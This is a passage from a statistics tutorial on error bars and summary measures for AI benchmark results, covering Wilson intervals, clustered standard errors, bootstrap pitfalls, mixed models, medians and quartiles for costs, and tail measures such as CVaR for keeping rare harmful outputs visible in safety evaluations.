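Error bars based on the SD fail most clearly when the mean is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every score is 1, so the SD is 0 and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The team found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

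To measure how often the intervals fail, they ran simulations in which they knew the true accuracy:

1. Draw 100 true accuracies, spread evenly at random between 0 and 1.
2. For each accuracy, simulate 200 sets of pass/fail answers at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. This gives 80,000 simulated evaluations.
3. Calculate intervals for each set by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.
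4. Count how often each interval contains the true accuracy. This share is the interval's *coverage*, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%.

With 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Calculating the coverage for ten questions in the same set-up gives about 77%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95% even in small samples.

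The ordinary interval estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, which is why it collapses when that accuracy is 100%. The *Wilson interval* instead tests every possible true accuracy θ. It keeps those for which the observed accuracy p lies within 1.96 standard errors, using θ itself to calculate the standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

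The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all true accuracies are equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the updated distribution for the true accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Correct out of 20 | CLT | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

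The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally covered the true accuracy at least as often as the CLT intervals did.

At 100 questions the disagreement with Miller is modest. An interval with 92.5% coverage would need to be about 10% wider to reach 95%. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it for pass/fail scores. It doesn't apply to graded scores or to success rates averaged over several attempts, which need the t interval or a model of the attempts. It also assumes that items are independent, and dependence between items can make the interval far less accurate than a small sample does.

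### Items that share a source

The derivation of σ²/n assumed that items were independent, so the products of different items' distances from the mean averaged 0. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss all of them, so the products for those questions are positive on average. A *clustered standard error* includes these products. To compute it, we add up the distances from the mean within each group, square each total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n.

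The correction can be large. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. The DROP questions therefore give about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent questions. On MGSM, which contains the same questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it rose by only a tenth.

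If every group has m items, the variance of the mean is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Here ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its grade-school maths templates into many versions. Qiu had a small maths model answer the questions, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from different numbers of templates:

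| Templates × versions | SD of the mean score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when redrawing whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so ten versions of one template added little to the first. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row while the true uncertainty more than tripled. (Its coverage starts above 95% because drawing templates without replacement from a limited pool makes the mean less variable.)

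The last column uses a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, which makes the same kind of correction as a clustered standard error. Its coverage is also too low when there are few templates, because ten templates provide little information about how much templates differ. On SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu drew 40 programming tasks at a time, redrawing whole code repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one.

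Qiu corrects the standard error by estimating ρ from earlier results. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on other questions gave ρ = 0.74, so with ten versions per template the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. Widening the intervals this way raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. For success within 16 attempts, however, the corrected intervals had only 76% coverage with ten templates.

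The groups must be ones that would change in a new version of the benchmark. Qiu also sorted MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The ordinary interval covered the mean in 58% of draws when each draw took its problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, and in 99% when every draw kept the same mix. So if an evaluator will always use the same mix of subjects, differences in scores between subjects are no reason to widen the interval.

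### Paired differences

Matching the items made the earlier comparison of two models on 1,000 items much more sensitive. How much matching helps depends on the correlation between the models' scores. If both models' mean scores have the same standard error and their per-item scores have correlation r, the standard error of the mean difference is √(1 − r) times what it would be with separate samples. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. At those correlations, pairing shrinks the standard error by 16% to 45% without requiring more items.

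Miller uses two fictional models to show how error bars can change a conclusion. Dreadnought seems to be ahead of Galleon because it scores 3.1 points higher on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MGSM, but 2.5 points lower on MATH. The standard errors of these paired differences are 2.1, 1.7 (clustered) and 0.7 points, respectively. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

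Pairing also reduces the number of items an evaluator needs. In another of Miller's examples, a benchmark needs 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between models whose scores correlate at 0.5. Without pairing, it would need about 1,450.

On small pass/fail benchmarks, the paired interval has the same weakness as the single-model one. If two models agree on all 20 questions, every difference is 0, so the standard error is also 0. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and found that all the non-Bayesian methods fell well short of their stated coverage on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between them. It also gives the probability that one model is better, which readers often want to know.

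### The bootstrap

The bootstrap redraws n items with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. For a plain mean, the bootstrap gives almost exactly the same standard error as the usual formula, so Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

The bootstrap can't make up for items missing from the sample. In the sample of 20 cheap tasks, every redraw contains only cheap tasks, so the bootstrap interval is as narrow and wrong as the t interval. Similarly, a model with 20 correct answers out of 20 scores 100% in every redraw.

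The bootstrap is more useful for statistics whose standard errors have no simple formula, such as medians, IQRs and trimmed means. It still needs a reasonable number of items. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and the bootstrap intervals were again too narrow in small samples. When items share a source, the bootstrap should resample whole sources rather than individual items.

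### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on similar items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its expected accuracy on all potential questions similar to those.

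The two estimates are usually similar, but their error bars differ. In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, the fixed part of the variance is 1/12 and the random part is 1/6 for a single attempt. Suppose the model makes five attempts at each of 100 items.

| Calculation | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | (1/6) / 500 | 1.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | (1/12 + 1/30) / 100 | 3.4 points |
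| All 500 answers treated as independent | (1/4) / 500 | 2.2 points |

Pooling all the answers, as in the last row, is a common mistake that gives the wrong interval for both quantities. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of the error with 16 models, each attempting 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times. For the typical model, pooling the 495 answers gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

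More attempts would not have helped much, because on average a model got the same result on every attempt for 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited attempts would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by at most 14% compared with a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues also derive the most economical number of attempts per problem. On their data it is about 0.53 × √(cost of a new problem ÷ cost of an attempt), or five attempts if a new problem costs 100 times as much as an attempt. They ran the models at a low randomness setting, and a higher one would probably make repeated attempts more useful.

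Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication. A report that presents a score as evidence of general skill should use the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider. The narrower interval, for benchmark accuracy, is suitable for checking things like whether a software update changed results on a company's own fixed test suite.

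### How a mixed model estimates item difficulty

Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which analyse the answers of many AI systems together. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability and each item a difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer is

**1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

An AI system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of answers. It also assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually normal, and estimates its width.

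This last assumption helps with items that every system fails. If such an item were fitted alone, its estimated difficulty would be infinite. The common distribution makes extreme difficulties unlikely, so the estimate is high but finite. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages a system's predicted success rate over the distribution of difficulties, including values that no item in the benchmark has.

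NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy of the methods compared, with similar point estimates. The models found chemistry questions harder than physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty.

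The method can also separate kinds of variation that the mean doesn't show. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question.

The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. If a benchmark combines ordinary items with a block of adversarial ones, a single normal distribution of difficulties may describe neither group. NIST notes that these models provide some ways to check their assumptions. Plotting the estimated difficulties is a sensible first check, since two humps would suggest that the groups need separate distributions.

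Mixed models can include other sources of variation too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and included the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the rankings was 0.94 or higher for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks covered only two or three scaffolds. Dividing the SD by √n accounts only for the choice of tasks, so an evaluator who wants to generalise about a model has to test it with several scaffolds.

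### Variation beyond the binomial

If a model has a fixed chance p of success on an item and its attempts are independent, the number of successes in k attempts follows a binomial distribution with variance kp(1 − p). When counts vary more than this, statisticians call them *overdispersed*. A *beta-binomial* model allows for this by letting p itself vary around its average. Its variance is

**kp(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)/(κ + 1)]**

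where a smaller κ means more extra variation. With p = 0.5, eight attempts and κ = 4, the SD of the number of successes rises from 1.4 to 2.2, and the chance of eight successes out of eight rises from 0.4% to 5.5%.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted both versions to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents. Even after they allowed for differences in ability and difficulty, the beta-binomial fitted markedly better on both benchmarks. Using the beta-binomial barely changed the rankings (correlation at least 0.995), but it showed that standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An interval that is too narrow could therefore make a close comparison look settled, even when the models are ranked correctly.

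Other agent evaluations show the same pattern. *HoF-Bench* (2026) measures whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities in repeated passes. There, the beta-binomial scored 155 points higher than the binomial on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21. UK AISI also found that the beta-binomial fit better on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, where agents tended to succeed nearly always or almost never.

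A better fit doesn't prove that one attempt affects the next. These models give an AI system the same chance of success on any two equally difficult items, so if an item happens to suit that system, its counts will look overdispersed even when every attempt is independent. Comparing whole runs can reveal causes that affect many items at once, such as an overloaded server or an unannounced change to the model. If attempts are independent, the mean over 100 items with evenly spread success rates should vary between runs with an SD of about 4 points, and a much larger spread would suggest such a cause.

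The simplest safe way to put error bars on generalized accuracy is to average the attempts at each item and calculate the SD of those averages across items. That SD includes any extra variation within an item, whatever its cause. It doesn't include variation that affects a whole run, so the attempts should come from separate runs on different days.

Evaluators who want to predict results over many attempts need a model of the success rates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions instead of one, so the model can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks. With five attempts per task, the model's predictions stayed close to a reference based on 80.

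### Median-of-means for heavy tails

Costs and running times can have such long tails that the sample mean is occasionally very far from the true mean. *Median-of-means* reduces this risk. The evaluator splits the items at random into equal batches, calculates the mean of each batch and reports the median of those means. One extremely expensive task can then distort only the mean of its own batch.

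Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) explain the advantage in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*. Let δ be the chance of missing the true mean by more than a chosen amount. Under heavy tails, the number of items needed can grow as a power of 1/δ with the sample mean, but grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ with median-of-means. In the worst case with finite variance, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% could take about 100 times as many items with the sample mean, but only about twice as many with median-of-means. Median-of-means can work even when the variance is infinite and the standard error formula has no meaning.

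The batches have to be large enough. If an evaluator splits the 400 tasks from the cost example into 10 batches of 40, a typical batch contains two expensive tasks and has a mean of $3.45, which is correct. With 40 batches of 10, about 60% of the batches contain no expensive task, so the median of the batch means is usually about $1. Adding more batches of 10 makes this wrong result even more likely.

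An evaluator who doesn't know how rare the expensive tasks are can't tell which batch size is safe. For benchmark costs, median-of-means is therefore more useful as a check on the sample mean than as the main reported figure. If the two differ greatly, a few items account for much of the total, and the report should give their number and cost next to the mean.

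## Summarising unbounded scores with the median and quartiles

Costs, running times, output lengths, speed-ups, distance errors and game scores tend to have a long upper tail, with modest scores on most items and very large ones on a few. The case for replacing the SD is strongest here, because the SD mostly reflects those few items, while the quartiles are ordinary values that a reader can interpret.

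### Twelve task costs

Suppose an agent spends these amounts, in dollars, on twelve tasks:

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12, 16, 30, 150

The mean is $20 and the SD is $41.75. "$20 ± 42" describes these costs poorly because ten of the twelve tasks cost less than the mean, and one SD below the mean is negative. The $150 task alone accounts for 88% of the variance.

An evaluator should plot the scores before choosing a summary. One dot per item along a line is enough. The plot can show two clusters, a run of zeros or many items at a time limit, which the quartiles may not show. If the scores form two equal clusters, the median can fall in the gap between them, where no item scored.

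If most of the dots are bunched at one end, a log scale helps. It puts $1 and $10 as far apart as $10 and $100. On that scale the $150 task accounts for 46% of the variance instead of 88%. Taking logs keeps the items in the same order, so the median and quartiles fall at practically the same costs on both scales. The mean changes, because averaging the logs and converting back gives the *geometric mean*, here $6.90.

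The geometric mean suits speed-ups. If a program runs one task twice as fast as before and another at half the speed, the speed-ups are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, which looks like an improvement, while their geometric mean is 1.

Logs don't work for zeros or negative scores, such as the cost of a free cached answer or the rescaled score of a game agent that plays worse than chance. The median can be computed from such scores directly. Some analysts instead add a small constant before taking logs, but the result depends heavily on the constant. For scores of 0 and 100, adding 1 and subtracting it afterwards gives a geometric mean of about 9, and doing the same with 0.01 gives about 1.

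The median of the twelve costs is $6. The quartiles depend on the software:

| Rule | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default in numpy | $2.75 | $13.00 | $10.25 |
| Medians of the lower and upper halves | $2.50 | $14.00 | $11.50 |
| Default in Python's `statistics.quantiles` | $2.25 | $15.00 | $12.75 |

Two standard Python functions can give IQRs that differ by 24% for the same scores. The positions they use for each quartile in the ordered scores differ by half a position, however many items there are. This rarely matters with 500 items unless there is a large gap in the scores near a quartile, but it matters with twelve, so the report should name the rule used.

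The report should also give both quartiles, because the interquartile range alone doesn't show skew. By numpy's rule, the lower quartile here is $3.25 below the median and the upper quartile is $7 above it.

The median and quartiles are also useful for running times when a benchmark applies the same time limit to every task, since nobody knows how long the stopped tasks would have taken. If fewer than a quarter of the tasks reach the limit, the median and both quartiles are the same as they would have been without it, while the mean is too low by an unknown amount.

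Finally, the median needs an interval, and the bootstrap can supply one:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import bootstrap

x = np.array([1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12, 16, 30, 150])
q1, med, q3 = np.percentile(x, [25, 50, 75])
ci = bootstrap((x,), np.median, method="percentile").confidence_interval
```

The 95% interval for the median runs from $2.50 to $14. It is close to the quartiles only because there are so few tasks. With 100 tasks, it would run from roughly the 40th-lowest cost to the 61st, while the quartiles would still be near the 25th and 75th. A large test on medical images shows why the `method` argument matters.

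### Replacing the SD in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its results can vary a lot between attempts. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses the IQR instead of the SD for three kinds of variation, and pairs each IQR with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), an average over the worst outcomes.

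| Variation | IQR of | CVaR of |
|---|---|---|
| Across time, within one training run | Changes between successive checks | Drops since the last check, and drops from the best score so far |
| Across training runs | Scores of separately trained agents | Final scores of those agents |
| Across rollouts | Scores when one trained agent repeats a task | The same scores |

For variation across time, they used changes in the score because an agent that improves steadily has widely spread scores without being unstable.

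Chan and colleagues argue against the SD because training scores are far from normal. The scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. The SD describes such scores badly, but the IQR may too, because it can jump once the smaller cluster holds more than a quarter of the scores, as happened with the adversarial items. Chan and colleagues also note that the IQR cuts off the tails, so they added the CVaR.

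They tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task, and four on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. The IQR of five runs, by numpy's rule, is the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest scores, so it is a rough estimate. On the robots, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

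None of these IQRs measures spread across items. Rewards on different tasks have different scales, so Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. Their work is therefore a direct precedent for using the IQR on repeated runs, but only an indirect one for using it on a benchmark's per-item scores.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, also use robust measures of spread for repeated rollouts. They prefer the median absolute deviation (MAD), though they say the IQR gives a better indication of the worst results. To compare agents, they subtract a user-chosen multiple of the spread from the average score. In their motivating example, two robots have the same average score, but one cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the second always cooks a slightly less impressive breakfast.

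Subtracting a multiple of the MAD can fail to penalise occasional bad results, as this example shows when we add numbers. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 10, a burnt one scores 0 and the second robot always scores 8.5. Both robots average 8.5. The first robot's median and quartiles are all 10, so its MAD and IQR are both 0, the same as the second robot's. Subtracting any multiple of the MAD therefore leaves the two tied, although the authors expect users to prefer the second. Subtracting a multiple of the SD would favour the second robot, because its SD is 0 and the first robot's is 3.6.

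### The interquartile mean

When researchers average scores over many games, a single game can have a large effect on the mean. They usually rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, but the rescaled scores have no upper limit. On a set of 55 Atari games, two agents scored above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean over all 55 games, almost as much as human-level play on the other 54 would add.

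Many researchers therefore reported the median over games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues object that an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They propose the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. For the twelve task costs, it discards the lowest three ($1, $2 and $2) and the highest three ($16, $30 and $150). The other six average $6.50.

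To compare the two statistics, they trained five published algorithms 100 times each on each of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per run. They then drew smaller sets of runs from these to see what a typical study would have reported. The experiment took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time.

The median was very noisy. Most earlier studies on these games had used three or five runs, but the median needed 50 to 100 to give a reasonably certain result. In one test, the team inflated the scores of an algorithm called SPR by a known percentage and checked whether a comparison would detect the increase. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs and a 10% improvement took 100, far more than with the interquartile mean.

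The median was also biased because it depends on the average score for each game. With few runs, noise in those averages shifts the median in a consistent direction. With five runs, the shift for SPR was 0.03, over a third of its average lead over a competing algorithm. Increasing the number of runs from three to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.05 and its expected interquartile mean by only 0.006.

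For error bars, Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game, redraw that game's runs with replacement.
2. Pool the redrawn scores and compute the interquartile mean.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

They checked the intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm. The intervals had good coverage with about ten or more runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

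This procedure redraws the runs and keeps the games fixed, so it estimates uncertainty for these 26 games only. When the team also redrew the games, on the larger Atari set, the intervals became much wider. Most language-model benchmarks have many items and few attempts at each. With one attempt per item, step 1 returns the same score every time and the interval has zero width. An evaluator who wants to generalise to similar items has to redraw the items.

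The interquartile mean can also miss progress on hard games. If an agent always fails the hardest fifth of the games, a new version that plays some of them slightly better may have exactly the same interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues accept that no single number is sufficient. They recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, and they suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs for measuring progress on hard games. On the 55-game set, the ranking of the algorithms depended on the choice of summary.

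The interquartile mean is now common in the field. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it with 95% intervals on 17 Atari games. They found that trained agents did much worse on slightly altered versions of the games, most of them simpler than the originals.

### Median output length in YapBench

YapBench uses the median to summarise language models' scores. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. For "Who wrote 1984?", the reference answer is "George Orwell". An item's score is the number of characters the model writes beyond the length of the reference answer. The score can't go below zero and has no upper limit.

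The prompts fall into three categories: 60 are unclear or empty, 126 are factual questions and 118 ask for one line of code. The team takes the median in each category to limit the effect of rare, very long responses, then averages the three medians to get a model's YapIndex. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least wordy of the 76 models, the medians are 18, 36 and 14 characters, and the index is 22.7.

GPT-5's median excess is 8.5 characters on factual questions, the lowest of any model, but 272.5 on unclear prompts. A single median over all 304 prompts would have hidden this difference.

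The intervals come from a percentile bootstrap that resamples prompts within each category 1,000 times. To save space, the leaderboard prints half the width of each interval after a "±" sign, as in 51.2 ± 20.6 for GPT-4. Borisov and colleagues point out that intervals for medians can be lopsided, which this format hides. Printing both endpoints would take little more room. The leaderboard also gives no quartiles, so a reader can't tell whether a model is always slightly wordy or usually brief but occasionally very wordy.

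The same benchmark uses a mean for its cost measure, the YapTax, which multiplies each answer's excess tokens by the model's price and averages over all prompts. GPT-4 is third best on the YapIndex but has the ninth-highest YapTax, $1.39 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4's price per token partly explains this, but price probably doesn't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, its index is slightly worse (99.2 against 97.0) but its YapTax is lower ($1.44 against $1.52). The median and the mean therefore rank the two settings in opposite orders, although both differences are small and the YapTax also weights the three categories differently.

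### Testing the intervals on medical images

The most thorough test of how reliable bootstrap intervals are for medians and IQRs comes from medical imaging. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied classification, where a model assigns each image to a category such as a diagnosis, and segmentation, where it outlines an organ or tumour and each image gets its own score. Some segmentation scores measure how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one and run from 0 to 1. Others measure the distance between the two outlines and have no upper limit.

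The team had results from 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks and 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, or 456 pairs of model and task. For each pair, they proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the real results and treat it as the whole population, so that the true mean, median or IQR is known.
2. Draw 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 250 images.
3. Calculate a 95% interval from each sample by several methods.
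4. Count how often the intervals contain the true value.

They took the curves from real data because none of the standard distributions they tried fitted most of the scores. The exceptions were two measures of average distance, which were roughly lognormal, so a log scale would suit them. They tested the median, IQR and trimmed mean (which is related to the interquartile mean) only on segmentation, because a classification score such as accuracy already summarises the whole sample.

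Skewed scores made confidence intervals for the mean less reliable. For Dice, an overlap score, the typical interval for the mean reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images. For one of the average-distance measures, it took about 75 images, and about 125 for the worst quarter of pairs. Skewness accounted for about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%. Intervals for the SD showed the same differences between measures, but intervals for the median, IQR and trimmed mean did not.

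Outliers had a similar effect. In the segmentation pairs where intervals for the mean had very poor coverage, the scores often included a few extreme values, which small samples can miss, as with the $50 tasks. For the same pairs, the percentile bootstrap gave good coverage for the median and the trimmed mean.

Measures of spread generally needed more images than measures of the centre. The SD always needed more than the mean, but the difference between the IQR and the median was clear only in samples of 10 or 25.

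The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the redrawn results, was the most dependable method overall. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts those percentiles for bias and skewness, was often better for the mean, especially in small samples of skewed scores. But its coverage for the median got worse as the sample grew, and it failed for the IQR of one distance measure.

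The twelve task costs show why BCa fails. To estimate its skewness correction, BCa leaves out one item at a time and recomputes the statistic. Leaving out any of the six cheapest tasks gives a median of $7, and leaving out any of the six most expensive gives $5. These twelve medians are symmetric about their mean, so the correction is zero no matter how expensive the last task is. If the sixth and seventh costs were equal, all twelve medians would be the same and the formula would divide zero by zero. An odd number of items is hardly better, because leaving one out gives at most three different medians.

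SciPy uses BCa by default, so an evaluator who leaves `method="percentile"` out of the code above gets the variant that fails for medians.

Much of this should carry over to AI benchmarks. The effect of skewness on intervals for a mean is mathematical and doesn't depend on what the scores measure, and the fault in BCa comes from the median itself. The sample sizes are also similar to those of many agent benchmarks. Ties between the middle scores may be more common in AI benchmarks, for example when the score is a count of steps or tokens.

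André and colleagues also assumed independent images, while benchmark items often share a source, which calls for resampling whole sources. Their smooth curves may give overly optimistic results for data with jumps near a quartile, such as the running times of an agent that restarts after each failure. An agent that spends 50 times the usual amount on one task in 20 produces a much heavier tail than any overlap score can have.

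### When the total matters

Intervals for the median hold up well because the median hardly depends on the tail. That is also the main objection to it, since the tail can account for most of the cost. Suppose agent A has the twelve costs above, and agent B spends exactly $10 on each of the same tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $6 | $10 |
| Interquartile mean | $6.50 | $10 |
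| Mean | $20 | $10 |
| Total for twelve tasks | $240 | $120 |

Agent A is cheaper than Agent B on eight of the twelve tasks, and its median and interquartile mean costs are lower, but its total cost is twice as high. Someone with a single task might reasonably choose A. A company that runs thousands of tasks should choose B, and the mean is the only average in the table that shows this.

The 95% t interval for agent A's mean is wide, from about −$7 to $47, because twelve tasks provide very little information about how often a $150 task occurs. That uncertainty affects the company's budget whether or not the report mentions it. Reporting the median instead, because its interval is narrower, would not answer the company's question.

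Another possible answer is that readers can work out the mean from the median and quartiles by assuming a lognormal distribution. The formula is

**mean = median × e^(s²/2), where s = ln(upper quartile ÷ lower quartile) / 1.349**

For agent A, s is 1.15 and the formula gives $11.64, but the actual mean is $20. The formula does even worse on the earlier example, in which 95% of tasks cost about $1 and the rest cost $50, giving just over $1 when the true mean is $3.45. The quartiles don't show how expensive the most expensive tasks are, so the formula can only estimate their effect on the mean.

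The reply works when nobody needs the total. Nobody uses the sum of an agent's scores on 55 Atari games, and the 50 on James Bond depends on how well the human testers played. Dropping such a score from the average loses little useful information. The total does matter when scores are in dollars, hours or tokens, because someone has to pay for all of them.

A report that averages speed-ups should also give the total time before and after, because neither the mean nor the median shows how much time a user saves by running all the tasks. Suppose a system makes a one-second task 100 times faster and a 1,000-second task 1.1 times faster. The mean and median speed-up are both about 50, but the total time falls only from 1,001 seconds to 909, an overall speed-up of 1.1.

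For costs, a report can fit both answers on one line: "12 tasks, total $240, mean $20; median $6, quartiles $2.75 and $13 (numpy default); most expensive task $150." This shows that half the tasks cost $6 or less and that one task accounts for 62.5% of the total.

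## Keeping rare failures visible in safety evaluations

Readers of a safety evaluation usually most need to know about the worst few items, but the interquartile range leaves these out because it describes only the middle half of the scores. By contrast, a report on costs can give the most expensive task last, after the figures for typical tasks.

### One thousand prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs a model many times on each of 1,000 prompts. The model never produces a harmful answer on 980 of the prompts, and it produces one half the time on the other 20. Each prompt's score is its *harm rate*, the share of answers that are harmful.

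| Figure | Value | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | About one answer in 100 is harmful, on any prompt |
| SD | 0.07 | Harm rates vary a little |
| IQR | 0 | The model behaves the same way on every prompt |
| 95th percentile | 0 | Even the difficult prompts are safe |
| Average over the worst 2% | 0.5 | Some prompts produce harm half the time |

Every figure is correct, but only the last shows the problem. The mean would also be 0.01 if every prompt had a harm rate of 1%, but the risk would be different. Someone who tries one of the 20 bad prompts ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with about 10% if every prompt had the 1% rate.

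By numpy's rule, the IQR would still be 0 if 249 of the 1,000 prompts produced a harmful answer every time. The mean would then be 0.249, about 25 times higher than before. A developer whose safety target is a low IQR could therefore meet it with failures on almost a quarter of the prompts. Fixing all of the original 20 bad prompts wouldn't change the IQR either. The 95th percentile is stricter, but it stays at 0 with up to 49 failing prompts.

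The SD does respond to the 20 prompts, but it doesn't show whether their scores are unusually high or low. Suppose a grader scores the severity of each answer from 0 to 1. If 980 answers score 0.5 and 20 score 1, the SD is 0.07. It is also 0.07 if the 20 score 0, which would make them the safest answers. On pass/fail scores, the SD is largest when half the prompts fail, so it falls if a model gets worse beyond that point.

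### Percentiles, tail averages and the worst case

An *upper percentile*, such as the 95th, is the score that 95% of prompts don't exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Chan and colleagues reported alongside the IQR, is here the average score among a stated worst fraction of prompts. The *worst case* is the single highest score. To calculate each measure with an interval:

1. Sort the prompts by harm rate.
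2. For a percentile, read off the score at that position. For CVaR, average the top scores, which for the worst 2% of 1,000 prompts means the top 20. For the worst case, take the highest score.
3. For the percentile and CVaR, calculate a percentile bootstrap interval by redrawing the prompts 10,000 times.
4. For the worst case, divide 3 by the number of prompts. With 95% confidence, no more than about that share of similar prompts have a higher harm rate than the worst one observed.

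Step 4 is different because the bootstrap can never redraw a prompt worse than those in the sample. Here the worst case is 0.5, and at most about 0.3% of similar prompts are worse. In Python, with `rates` as an array of harm rates, CVaR takes a few lines:

```python
def cvar(v, share=0.02):
    k = max(1, round(share * len(v)))
    return np.sort(v)[-k:].mean()

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
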